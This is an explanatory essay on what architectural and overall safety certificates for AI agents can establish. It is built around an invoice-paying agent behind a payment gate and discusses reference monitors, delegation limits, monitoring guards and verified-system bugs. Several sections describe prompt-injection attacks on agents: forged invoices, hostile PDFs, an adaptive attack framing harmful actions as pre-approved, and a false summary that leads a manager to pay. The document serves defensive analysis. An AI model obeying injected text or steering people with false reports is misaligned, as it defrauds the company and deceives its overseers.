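# Certifying an AI system's architecture and certifying its overall safety: how threat models are scoped and what they exclude

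## What a safety certificate says

A certificate is a formal statement by an assessor that a named object meets stated requirements under stated conditions. Aviation regulators certify aircraft, and government schemes certify smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. An assessor could certify either that an AI system's construction rules out certain failures or that the system is acceptably safe in use. The second claim is much broader and needs different evidence.

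Suppose a company connects an AI agent (a language model that can act through other software) to its accounts mailbox. The model reads each incoming email, picks out the invoices and proposes payments. Every proposal goes to a small conventional program, the payment gate. Only the gate holds the credentials for the company's bank account, so the model cannot send money itself. The gate forwards a payment only if the payee is on a list of approved suppliers and the amount is no more than €10,000. The company's certificate states that the agent can pay only approved suppliers, up to €10,000 at a time.

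Even if the certificate is true, the finance director may still wonder whether the agent will pay the same invoice twice, or pay a genuine supplier for goods that never arrived. The certificate also doesn't rule out forty payments of €9,900 to one supplier in an afternoon, or an email reply that gives the company's price list to a stranger, since sending an email is not a payment. The wording doesn't show who may add a name to the supplier list or how thorough the assessor was.

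### The general form of a certified claim

A certificate of this kind has the same gaps whatever the product, and they are easier to find with the claim in a general form:

> System S, inside boundary B, has property P against threats T, provided assumptions A hold, with confidence c.

For the invoice agent, the letters come out roughly like this:

- S is the agent in one version and configuration: the model, its connection to the mailbox, the payment gate and the links between them.
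- B, the system boundary, is the line between what the assessor examines and what counts as environment. The model and the gate lie inside it. The bank, the supplier list and the finance staff who maintain that list lie outside.
- P is the property that every payment the agent triggers goes to an account on the list and does not exceed €10,000.
- T covers hostile text in an email and any output the model might produce, for whatever reason. It does not cover a burglar at the server that runs the gate.
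- A includes two facts about the company: only finance staff can edit the supplier list, and nobody has given the agent another way to pay.
- c rests on the work the assessor did, for instance a review of the gate's source code and two weeks of attempted attacks.

Written as logic, the certificate is a conditional: if A holds and the attack is one of those in T, then P holds. Confidence attaches to that conditional as a whole. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, treat confidence as a subjective probability, so that an assessor who is 95% confident expects to be wrong one time in twenty. Now let a be the probability that, in the company's real setting, the assumptions hold and the attacks stay within T. All that follows about the property itself is

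Pr(P holds) ≥ c + a − 1.

With c = 0.99 and a = 0.80, the guaranteed figure is 0.79. A perfect proof about the agent (c = 1) would raise it only to 0.80. The assessment provides only c, so someone else has to determine a.

### Two claims that differ in kind

An architecture consists of a system's parts, the connections between them and the authority each part has. An architectural claim is a claim that the way a system is built guarantees a specific property, whatever some of its parts do. The invoice certificate is an example. The gate, not the model, has the authority to pay, so P holds even if the model misreads an invoice or obeys a fraudster's instructions.

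An overall safety claim is a claim that the total risk, from all causes, of a system doing unacceptable harm in its real setting is acceptably low. It has the same general form as a claim about the system's architecture but different contents.

P becomes a statement about risk. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the guide for writers of safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. *Risk and Safety*, a page from the industrial sensor maker Keyence, concludes that some tolerable risk remains in anything called safe. Somebody therefore has to decide what is tolerable. Bloomfield and Rushby, who have long worked on the assurance of critical systems, consider this a social and political question, and the answers vary a lot. By one judgment they report, death by autonomous vehicle is 100 times less tolerable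 than death in an accident caused by a human driver. The company would have to settle what losses it accepts, how often, and whether losses to its suppliers count. A figure such as "fewer than one serious loss in ten years" would then be part of P, while the assessor's 95% is a separate judgment that belongs to c.

For a safety certificate, the threat model T expands to cover every cause of harm, including duplicate payments, leaked correspondence, and finance staff who stop checking the agent's work because it is usually right.

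The assumptions change most. For the architectural claim, the assessor can assume that the supplier list is intact. For the overall claim, the assessor has to include the likelihood of a corrupted list, because that is one way the harm can happen. Some assumptions will remain, but they need evidence, and the chance that they fail is part of the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. Engineers usually argue such claims in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

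Making the invoice certificate stricter does not establish the larger claim that the agent is acceptably safe. If the company cut the ceiling to €100 and commissioned a mathematical proof of the gate's code, the certificate would still cover only payees and amounts, and would still depend on a trustworthy supplier list. The larger claim does not require the smaller one either. A firm with no gate, whose agent can pay anyone, might still make a good case that the agent is acceptably safe if it keeps only €200 in the agent's account and nothing confidential in the mailbox.

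Critical-systems engineers Bloomfield and Rushby argue that hazards lie in the environment, so it makes sense to discuss safety only for a system together with its surroundings. They cite the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, but certifies software only for its role in a specific function of a specific airplane.

### Threats, hazards and what a claim leaves out

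The Common Criteria (2022), the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, defines a threat as an adverse action by a threat agent on an asset. A fraudster who emails a forged invoice is a threat agent, but malice is not required, since the standard's examples of threat agents also include users who make honest mistakes, computer processes and accidents. A threat does require an event that damages something of value.

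A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, whether or not anyone intends it. Johner Institute's *hazard and hazardous situation* explains the definitions in ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, where a hazard is a potential source of harm and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. One hazard in the invoice agent is that text from strangers can set off payments. A fraudster can exploit this, but it can also cause harm by accident, as when a supplier sends a reminder with last month's invoice attached and the agent pays it again. An analyst who starts by asking how the company might lose money will probably find this case quickly, while one who starts by listing attackers can easily miss it.

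A threat model specifies both T and A by stating what is protected, who or what threatens it, what capabilities that threat has, and which assumptions apply. It can have two kinds of gap, which cause different kinds of failure.

An assumption is a condition in the environment that must hold for the claim to be true, but that the assessment does not establish. Common Criteria evaluators accept assumptions as true without testing them. If someone in the IT department later lets the agent use a company card, the assumption that it has no other way to pay becomes false, the agent can pay anybody, and the guarantee no longer holds. An exclusion is a threat, hazard, component or use that the assessor deliberately leaves out. If the certificate excludes fraud by approved suppliers, and the agent pays one of them €8,000 for paper it never delivered, the company loses the money even though the gate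 worked as certified and the guarantee still holds.

Drafters can often write the same gap as either an assumption or an exclusion. The Common Criteria give the example of a requirement that administrators do not behave maliciously. Although worded as a condition on the customer's staff, it removes the malicious insider from the threat model. The standard suggests that the customer might write punitive sanctions into employment contracts, but no evaluator will check whether that works. Other threats are neither assumed away nor excluded because nobody thought of them. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish these unknown threats from known ones that engineers ignored or judged not credible. Only known threats can appear on a list of exclusions, so a short list may mean that the assessment covered most threats or that the assessors failed to think of many.

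Safety and security are also distinct, although the AI field tends to use "safety" for both. In the classical usage that Bloomfield and Rushby follow, safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, and security concerns the harm the environment may do to the system. If an agent loses a small supplier's invoices and the supplier goes out of business, that is a safety problem, and it can happen even when the system is perfectly secure. An email that hijacks the model is a security problem, and it is also a safety problem if the hijacked agent harms someone outside the system.

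Readers can easily read too much into the word "safety". The 1990 edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51, since superseded, advised against using it as a descriptive adjective because readers were likely to take it as a guarantee of freedom from risk. The guide recommended naming the objective where possible, as in "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet". Under that advice, the company's certificate would be called a payment-limit certificate.

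### The vocabulary of the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria already has established terms for most of the letters in the general form. Government bodies from twelve countries jointly hold the text, which is also published as the international standard ISO/IEC 15408. The introductory part of that standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), was published in its fifth edition in May 2026.

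The target of evaluation (S inside B) is the software, firmware or hardware that evaluators examine, possibly with its guidance documents. It need not be a whole product, but the standard forbids presenting the evaluation of a part as an evaluation of the whole. Everything outside the target is the operational environment, which evaluators do not evaluate.

The placement of the boundary matters because the standard allows assumptions about the environment but not about the target's own behaviour. If the language model is inside the boundary, the company cannot assume that it behaves well, and the assessor has to show that P holds even if it doesn't. If the company draws the boundary around the gate alone, the model becomes part of the environment, and the company may make assumptions about it that no one will test, though evaluators can still object to one that is plainly unrealistic. The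 certified property also narrows, from what the agent can pay to what the gate lets through.

The security target is the document that fixes P, T and A for one product. Its security problem definition lists threats, the organisation's own security rules and assumptions, and the requirements that the product must meet follow from these. A protection profile states security needs for a whole category of products, independently of any implementation. A group of banks could write one for payment agents, and each vendor would then write a security target that conforms to it. The EU's certification scheme uses the same two terms (EUR-Lex, 2025). Because certification bodies certify against the security target, two invoice agents can hold certificates from the same scheme for quite different properties.

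Evaluators under the Common Criteria judge whether controls are sufficient, meaning they would counter the threats if they did what their makers claim, and correct, meaning they actually do it. They make both judgments against the security problem definition, which the standard treats as axiomatic. How the company arrived at that definition is out of scope. If the definition omits duplicate invoices, even a flawless evaluation won't cover them. The result can also depend heavily on the definition's assumptions, as it did in the evaluation of Windows 2000.

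Assurance means grounds for confidence that the target meets its functional requirements. Part 5 of the Common Criteria (2022) defines seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, each a package of work for developer and evaluator. Higher levels require a broader, deeper and more rigorous examination, which is weighed against its cost. At EAL1, evaluators can test the product against its specification, read the guidance and search public sources for potential weaknesses without the developer's help. EAL2 adds design information and the developer's own test results. At EAL4, evaluators also examine the implementation. This is probably the highest level that is economically feasible to retrofit to an existing product line.

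An assurance level therefore describes how thoroughly a product was evaluated. The EU's Cybersecurity Act makes this part of the legal definition, stating that a level "as such does not measure the security" of the product (EUR-Lex, 2025). Suppose one vendor's agent is certified at EAL5 for enforcing the supplier list and the €10,000 ceiling, while a competitor's is certified at EAL2 for enforcing both, rejecting duplicates and capping the daily total. The buyer of the EAL5 agent has stronger evidence for its claims, but those claims cover fewer protections.

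The separation is not complete, because a higher level extends T somewhat, to stronger attackers on the same assets, while P stays as the security target defined it. Evaluators at EAL2 and EAL3 check resistance to attackers with "basic" attack potential, a measure that combines expertise, resources and motivation with features of the weakness itself. At EAL4 the attacker is one grade stronger, and above that the vulnerability analysis becomes more demanding again. A weakness that only an attacker stronger than the evaluation assumed could use is called a residual vulnerability. According to a recital in the Cybersecurity Act as adopted, *Regulation (EU) 2019/881 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), even a high level of certification cannot guarantee that a product is completely secure.

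Permission to operate is a separate step, which ISO/IEC call accreditation. In this step, an authority allows a product to run in its full operational environment, including the non-IT parts. The evaluation result is one input to that decision, and accreditors must make their own provision for everything the evaluators were not equipped to assess. For the invoice agent, someone would have to ask at this stage who edits the supplier list and what happens when the same invoice arrives twice.

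## What certifying an architecture can establish

The invoice certificate holds no matter how badly the language model behaves, which is why architectural claims are attractive for AI. A competent reviewer can read the payment gate's code, but nobody can work out from a large model's billions of weights what it will do with every possible email.

Testing the model harder is a poor substitute for certifying the architecture. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give the arithmetic for commercial aircraft, where catastrophic failures should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about even. Showing by testing alone that an aircraft meets the target would therefore take some 115,000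 years.

Language models also face attackers, who may plant instructions in text that a model will read, in the hope that the model follows them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An attacker can try it repeatedly, since anyone can send the invoice agent a hundred emails. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since superseded, in which injections against a coding agent succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

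### A component the model cannot bypass

The payment gate is an example of a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempted action against a policy. The idea goes back to J. P. Anderson's 1972 planning study for the US Air Force. As Narisetty and colleagues summarise it, the monitor must be always invoked, tamperproof and small enough to verify.

"Always invoked" means that no action reaches its target without passing the check. For the invoice agent, an assessor tests this by looking for copies of the bank credentials outside the gate and for other ways to pay, such as a supplier's web shop with stored card details.

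"Tamperproof" covers the data the gate consults as well as its code. Suppose the agent can file a request to change a supplier's bank details, and an overnight script applies such requests automatically. The agent can then choose where the money goes without changing the gate's code.

The requirement that a gate be small enough to verify rules out most sophisticated designs. The payment gate makes only two simple checks, and a reviewer can follow every path through its code. No reviewer could verify a second language model that flagged suspicious payments, even though it might catch more fraud. The same email that misled the first model might also mislead the second.

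When all three requirements hold, the guarantee follows in a few steps. Let m be any output of the model, and let g(m) be what the gate sends to the bank in response. The gate's code ensures that

> for every m, g(m) is either nothing or a payment of at most €10,000 to a listed supplier.

Every payment passes through the gate, and the gate sends only payments that meet the limits, so every payment sent meets them. This conclusion doesn't depend on any premise about the model, so it holds even if the model has some aim of its own.

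This method can secure only properties that the gate can check against trustworthy data at the moment of the action. Biba's integrity model, a formal security policy from 1977, shows how restrictive that is. Under Biba's rules, a program that reads untrusted data drops to a lower integrity level, where it may not authorise a high-integrity action. Applied strictly, the rules would stop the invoice agent from paying anything, because every invoice arrives in an email from outside.

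The gate gets around this by accepting payment proposals drawn from untrusted text and using trusted records to limit them. The company has a trusted record of its suppliers, but unless it also has one of what they delivered, the gate cannot check the deliveries. Narisetty and colleagues regard tasks like this one, where untrusted content has to drive a consequential action, as the deepest open problem for this type of defence.

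### Authority that can only shrink

Agents increasingly hand parts of their work to other agents, and a certificate then has to cover whatever authority goes with the work. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, treats the whole chain of delegation as the party that is acting. Each link i in the chain records who holds the authority, the set Kᵢ of permitted operations, when the delegation began and when it expires. The central rule is that a delegate's set must be contained in the delegator's:

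> Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ.

When an agent attempts an action, the policy engine removes expired permissions and computes the intersection of all the sets in the chain, K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ. The action needs a permission in K*.

Suppose the finance director may read attachments, propose payments and edit the supplier list. She allows the invoice agent to read attachments and propose payments, and the agent allows a specialised PDF-reading model only to read attachments. The intersection of the three sets of permissions is "read attachments". A hostile PDF that takes over the reading model therefore cannot make it propose a payment, and adding a fourth agent to the chain cannot enlarge the intersection.

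If every delegation obeys the containment rule, the intersection is the last set in the chain. Computing it is still useful because it repeats, at the time of use, a check that should have happened at the time of delegation. Each delegator also signs its link, so an attacker must forge a signature or steal a key to alter the chain. Permissions always expire, and a delegate's permission cannot outlast the delegator's.

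Tallam argues that this design rules out the "confused deputy" problem, in which a caller with little authority induces a more powerful program to misuse its own. That is right when the caller is a link in the chain. The stranger who emails a forged invoice is not a link, so the stranger's lack of authority never enters the intersection, and a hijacked invoice agent can still do anything the director allowed it to do. In Tallam's own worked example of a hostile email, the protection comes instead from either the user never having had the relevant permission or a separate rule that forbids sending material outside the company after reading internal messages. Shrinking authority limits the damage from a compromised agent to what its delegators allowed it to do, but the rule permits the director to delegate everything she has, in which case it limits the damage very little.

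### Guards around learned components

Civil aviation grades the rigour of development from level A, for the most critical functions, to level E. Aviation engineers have long placed simple monitors around complicated functions, and several groups have examined whether the same designs work when the function is a neural network. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) review the standard patterns. In the simplest pattern, a single component does the job and has to meet the full requirement alone. They consider this unlikely to be acceptable for a learned component with even a moderate safety requirement, because engineers have no agreed way to measure its failure rate or demonstrate its assurance.

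In the active-monitor pattern, a monitor watches the complex function and disconnects it, or marks its output invalid, when something is wrong. Designers can assign level A to the simple monitor and level C to the complex function. The pattern assumes that losing the function matters less than getting a wrong answer from it. This suits the invoice agent, because a blocked invoice can wait for review. An aircraft in flight often cannot do without the function, so designers add a conventionally assured backup that takes over when the monitor detects a problem. This combination of monitor, switch and backup around an untrusted function is called runtime assurance.

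The lower grade for the learned component comes with conditions. Where the surrounding wrapper is at level A, current practice requires that:

- the learned component itself meets at least level C, and the designers have not already claimed the same reduction elsewhere in the design;
- the monitor correctly detects every failure condition of the learned component, in all operating conditions;
- no failure of the learned component can cause the monitor to fail.

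Fenn and colleagues think engineers could achieve the last of these by isolating the monitor, but they find it unclear whether anyone can meet the other two for learned components. Many monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs are themselves built with machine learning. A monitor that checks only outputs doesn't require a model of how the network works, but it needs a precise definition of a safe output.

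The payment gate has such a definition because the company wrote one, but for many physical systems the definition depends on facts that only another learned component can supply. Bloomfield and Rushby use this distinction to classify guarded systems. A drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a given block of airspace is "assuredly guarded" because conventional navigation equipment can determine its position and a conventional guidance system can take over if it strays. A self-driving car is different because its guard needs to locate pedestrians. In the fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018, the car's sensors detected the victim 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software repeatedly changed its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other objects and never correctly predicted her path. Even a flawless safety check on the car's planned path would have relied on the same faulty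 information.

Some simpler guards avoid learned perception, but they cover less. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. Adding a second, independently built perception system probably helps too. If each system failed once in 10,000 demands and the failures were independent, both would fail once in 100 million. But engineers can't feasibly validate that independence, and some scenes are hard for every system.

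Their more promising suggestion is to change the job so that a conventional guard can do the checking, for example by running an autonomous shuttle bus on a dedicated track. The same approach works in an office. To guarantee that an agent never pays for undelivered goods, the guard would need a record of what has arrived. If that record comes from a vision model reading photographs of delivery notes, the guard is only as reliable as the model. If warehouse staff scan barcodes into a database, the guard can simply compare two numbers, although the guarantee then assumes that the staff scan correctly.

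### The five-plane architecture and its exclusions

Tallam's design, published in June 2026, extends the reference monitor to agents with many tools. One policy engine makes every decision, and four layers of infrastructure that companies already operate carry out those decisions: the network, the identity system, the machines the agent runs on, and the data stores. Tallam calls the engine and the four layers the five planes. The policy engine is named the "reasoning plane", but it is separate from the language model that does the agent's reasoning.

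The engine can intervene at seven points, from the moment the agent forms a plan to the sealing of the audit record. It can allow, refuse, pause, rewrite or roll back an action, defer it until some condition holds, refer it to a person, or narrow the agent's permissions. It also keeps a memory of the session, so an agent that has read a confidential document can lose the right to send messages outside the company for the rest of the session, even though either step alone would be permitted. The payment gate has no such memory, so it lets through forty payments of €9,900 that a gate with a running total could stop.

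Tallam states four invariants, properties that should hold in every run of the system.

| Invariant | What should always be true | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Composed authority | No action goes ahead on the approval of one plane alone. The engine has decided, and each relevant plane has carried out its part. | Every plane accepts the engine's directives and reports the result. |
| Mediation coverage | The engine is present at every observable point in the agent's work and can intervene there. | The agent software gives the engine access at all seven points. |
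| Bounded composite authority | No action uses a permission outside the intersection of the delegation chain, and any alteration of the chain causes a signature failure. | Signing keys stay secret. |
| Evidence sufficiency | Every decision leaves a record of who acted, with what authority, on what, under which policy and with what result, and alterations are detectable. | The protection of the records has its root outside the engine. |

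Tallam describes these invariants as "argued structurally, not formally proved". The argument is tightest for bounded authority. One step of the decision procedure refuses any action whose permission is missing from K*, and later steps can only restrict the action further, so they cannot restore the permission. This argument covers only the procedure as written, and Tallam lists as unsolved the separate task of showing that a particular product follows it with a large policy and long delegation chains.

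Mediation coverage is further from present practice. All agent software exposes the point at which a tool call leaves the system, but few products expose the point at which the system forms a plan, which Tallam considers the most valuable place to intervene. A system with access only at the tool call covers one of seven points. An assessor could perhaps certify such a system's limits on single calls, but not the second invariant.

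Tallam also wrote a reference implementation of the policy engine and tested it. In 5,000 randomly generated delegation chains of up to six links, the permissions it computed always matched the formal intersection. It also rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a permission that the delegator did not hold. A decision took about 5 to 15 microseconds on average, far less than the 100 milliseconds or more that an agent's action typically takes. In 1,000 synthetic workflows, an auditor's reconstruction from incomplete records never omitted an action that had happened.

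Each record in the audit log is cryptographically linked to the one before. Tallam deleted one record at random in each of 2,000 trials, and the linking alone exposed 88.2% of the deletions. It missed those at the end of the log, where the most recent payment would be, because no later record existed to reveal the gap. Periodically signing the latest entry raised detection to 100%.

Five thousand successes without a failure imply, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.06% for chains generated in the same way. That bound may not hold against an attacker, who would choose the chain instead of drawing it at random. The implementation also simulates the agent and the four infrastructure planes, so the measurements show only that the engine's code matches its specification in the cases tried. No one has yet reported a test of the full design with a live agent, and Tallam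 calls this the paper's most important open problem.

The threat model covers seven threats, among them prompt injection, chains of harmless steps with a harmful result, and agents that evade an approval rule by reaching the same effect through another tool. Tallam's argument that five planes are enough is relative to this list: each of the seven is addressable by at least one plane. The paper also gives a separate list of what lies out of scope:

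- the integrity and alignment of the model, including whether its outputs are accurate;
- the integrity of the hardware and computing platform, which the design takes as given;
- side channels, meaning leaks through timing, power use and similar traces;
- denial of service, where an attacker exhausts the system's resources.

Some of these are strictly exclusions, and others are assumptions that the invariants depend on. If an attacker floods the agent with emails until it stops, the harm occurs but the four invariants can still hold. If the hardware is compromised, an attacker may be able to change the engine's decisions, and the invariants fail. A compromised policy engine would have the same effect. Tallam calls this catastrophic, places the engine inside the trusted boundary and leaves attacks on it out of the seven threats.

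The model is excluded because the design "governs action, not model behavior". The architecture does not stop an agent from consistently making poor choices within its permissions. Tallam calls it a necessary layer but not a sufficient one, and cites inaccurate summaries as an example of a problem it does not address.

### What a permission layer stopped in tests

Progent, a permission layer that Shi and colleagues described in 2025, gives some idea of how such designs perform with a real model. It checks each tool call's name and arguments against a set of rules. Narisetty and colleagues write that Progent's developers reported that it cut the success rate of injections from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking and travel tasks with 629 attack cases.

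Those attacks were a fixed set. Defences that work inside the model had looked equally strong against fixed sets, but when Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of twelve such defences, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most. Narisetty and colleagues therefore tested Progent with an attack designed for it. They ran Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on three of AgentDojo's four sets of tasks, using the first eight user tasks in each set with all of that set's injections. They compared an unprotected agent, Progent under the benchmark's standard attack, and Progent under the adapted attack, and repeated the study three times.

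| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Mean attack success** | **25.8%** | **4.2%** | **2.6%** |
| Mean task completion | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent cut the number of successful attacks to about a sixth, and the adapted attack did no better than the standard one. The workspace tasks cannot be used to judge Progent, because the model ignored the injections there even without a defence.

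With the protection, task completion fell by two fifths, and the agent needed about fifteen times as many language model calls per task. An agent that does less will also carry out fewer injected instructions, so part of the drop in successful attacks might come from lost ability. The banking results suggest that this is not the main explanation, since task completion there stayed at 31.9% while successful attacks fell to a tenth.

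The adapted attack targeted the weakest part of Progent's design, the language model that writes the rules and can widen them as the task goes on. The program that checks actions against those rules is fixed, but relying on a model to write them makes it harder to meet the requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to verify. The attack was worded to make a harmful action look like a routine, already approved step, so that the model would permit it. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that this softer wording also made the agent less likely to act on the injection at all. If so, the 2.6% may be due as much to the weakness of the attack as to the strength of the defence.

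They also list other limits. They tested one defence against one family of attacks on a weak model. The same small model wrote the rules, whereas Progent's developers had used GPT-4o. They left out the travel tasks because the model got stuck in long loops. They did not try attacks optimised with access to the model's weights, or attacks that use only permitted actions. The results have not been peer reviewed, and their company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on the same principle. They call the contrast with the twelve broken defences suggestive.

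Certifying Progent's architecture would mean claiming that no tool call outside the current rules ever runs. That claim could be true while 4.2% of attacks succeed, because the rules may permit the harmful call. The published rates combine failures of enforcement with failures of the rules, and only enforcement failures would count against the architecture. An assessor would get better evidence about enforcement from the code that checks tool calls against the rules.

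CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, relies less on the rules. It plans the steps of a task from the user's trusted request, so text read later cannot change which steps run. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injections within its threat model succeeded against it. CaMeL's developers showed two ways to leak information from it through side channels, such as whether an error occurs. These leaks can happen without any tool call that breaks the rules.

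### A false summary and a genuine approval

Suppose an approved supplier sends the company an invoice for €14,000. The gate blocks the payment because it is over the ceiling, so under the company's procedure the invoice goes to a manager with a short summary by the agent. The agent writes that the goods arrived on Tuesday and that the price matches the purchase order, but neither is true. The supplier may have hidden an instruction in the invoice, or the model may have made a mistake. The manager reads the summary, logs in to the bank and pays. The company has lost €14,000 even though the agent made no forbidden payment.

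The payment did not violate the architectural claim. The certificate limits what the agent can pay, and the agent paid nothing. The manager made the payment with her own credentials and authority, and the money never passed through the gate.

The certified property covers "every payment the agent triggers", which is ambiguous. In ordinary speech, the agent triggered this payment, because the manager would not have paid without the false summary. On that reading the claim is false, and it was already false when certified, because any text the agent writes could persuade someone to pay, and no gate on the agent's own payments can prevent that. The assessor examined the gate, so the evidence supports only the narrower reading, which a careful drafter would state as "every payment the gate sends to the bank".

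The claim fails as written, however, if the manager's approval goes back to the gate and the gate then sends the €14,000, because the certified component has exceeded its certified limit. The company could fix the claim by adding "unless a manager approves". The claim would then hold despite the false summary, but above €10,000 it would offer no more protection than the manager's judgment, which is based on text from the untrusted model.

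Tallam's architecture would give the same result. The policy engine refers the payment to a person, the person approves it, and the audit record correctly shows who approved what under which rule. All four invariants hold. The false summary falls under the exclusion for model quality, even if an injection caused it. Narisetty and colleagues describe harm through text as a general limit of defences that check actions, and note that CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude it. They expect the problem to grow as agents produce more text that people act on.

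Tightening the gate can make harm by this route more likely. If the company lowers the ceiling from €10,000 to €100, nearly every invoice goes to the manager, who has less time for each and relies more on the summaries. Tallam warns that people who receive too many approval requests with too little context end up rubber-stamping them. He leaves the design of good approval requests as an open problem.

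Architecture can solve part of the problem. The gate, rather than the model, could assemble the approval screen from the original invoice, the agreed price in the purchasing database and the delivery entry in the warehouse system. An assessor could then certify that every figure on the screen comes from a named company record. For the €14,000 invoice, the screen would have shown an empty delivery field, though the manager could still have approved the payment without looking at it.

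## Why a sound architecture does not make a safe system

The company in the last example lost €14,000 while its certificate, read narrowly, stayed true. A finance director who buys an agent because of such a certificate is drawing an inference with four premises:

1. The architecture has property P.
2. P blocks every threat in the threat model.
3. The assumptions hold in use.
4. The threat model covers every serious route to harm.

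If all four are true, no serious route to harm remains and the agent is acceptably safe. The assessor's work supports roughly the first two. The other two depend on the company and its surroundings, which the assessor did not examine.

Small doubts add up, as they do in the certificate's confidence figure. If each of the four premises has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true may be as low as 80%. If any premise is false, the certificate no longer gives a reason to expect safety, though harm won't necessarily follow.

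### Bugs in systems with mathematical proofs

Formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a program meets a written specification, is about the strongest evidence an assessor can have that a system has a given property. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three research prototypes with such proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each prototype runs on several computers that must stay consistent when one crashes or a message is lost. The researchers found the bugs by reading the code, repeating and dropping network messages, and simulating disk errors.

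| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer (unverified code that connects the proved program to the network and disk) | 11 | A Verdi server crashed when a request arrived in pieces. |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out a repeated request twice. |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the proof checker had crashed. |
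| Proved protocols (the rules by which the computers coordinate) | 0 | |

The tool bugs undermine the premise that the system has P. IronFleet's developers had packaged a 64-bit proof checker with 32-bit libraries, so the checker crashed. The build tool read only the first message in the output, missed the crash report and accepted the program. It would have accepted any program, including one that asserted a falsehood.

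The specification bugs raise doubts about whether P blocks the threats. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and a server should then act on it only once. IronFleet's server did this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the server's duplicate check by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug because, as they understood it, the guarantee they had proved did not include protection against duplicates. The invoice certificate has a similar gap, since hostile text in an email can still make the agent pay a listed supplier twice.

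How to classify the eleven shim-layer bugs depends on what the certificate covers. If it covers the whole server, the server did not have P. If it covers only the proved code, the proof stands, but an assumption about the neighbouring code was false. Chapar's developers took the second view of three of their bugs, saying that their guarantee holds if communication works as their model specifies. But Chapar's servers exchanged updates over a network protocol that can lose or repeat messages. After one repeated message, a client could read the reply to a request, then look up the request itself and get an older value.

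The payment gate could fail in the same way. Suppose a proof shows that the gate never approves more than 1,000,000 cents, but the bank's software reads the number it receives as euros. The gate approves a payment of 950,000 cents (€9,500), and €950,000 leaves the account.

The study also gives good reason to value proofs. The researchers spent more than eight months searching the three verified prototypes for bugs, looked specifically for protocol bugs, and found none of that kind. They then sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, and each system had at least one protocol bug. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Three prototypes and 16 bugs are also a small sample.

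Newer evidence mostly fits this pattern. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes testing a file-compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. More than 105 million automated test runs exposed no memory errors in the program's own code, but they did expose one in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program relies on, and a crash in a part of the compression program that nobody had verified.

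Proved code can still contain flaws, however. The preprint *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries that their developers had partly verified. Nine were in unverified code, but four were in the verified specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a false proof. Karthikeyan Bhargavan of Cryspen, the company behind one of the libraries, gave a different account in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). Bhargavan wrote in February, before the final version of the preprint appeared, that nobody had so far found a bug in that library's verified code.

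Fonseca and colleagues traced all the critical tool bugs to code outside the core that reasons about proofs, but in July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a bug in the core itself that could have let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) adds that such a program could already do this in cruder ways, and that the bug did not affect the recommended method for checking untrusted proofs.

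Two months later, the security company Trail of Bits produced a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean marked as correct. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that one text function had a logical definition that disagreed with its compiled code, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction. The core was not at fault, and Lean's list of the proof's assumptions included an extra one that would have alerted a careful reader.

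An assessor can therefore be quite confident about a component as small as the payment gate, but should spend much of the effort on the surrounding code that the proof does not cover. In the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, the faulty connecting code was typically only a few hundred lines long.

### Why regulators certify whole aircraft

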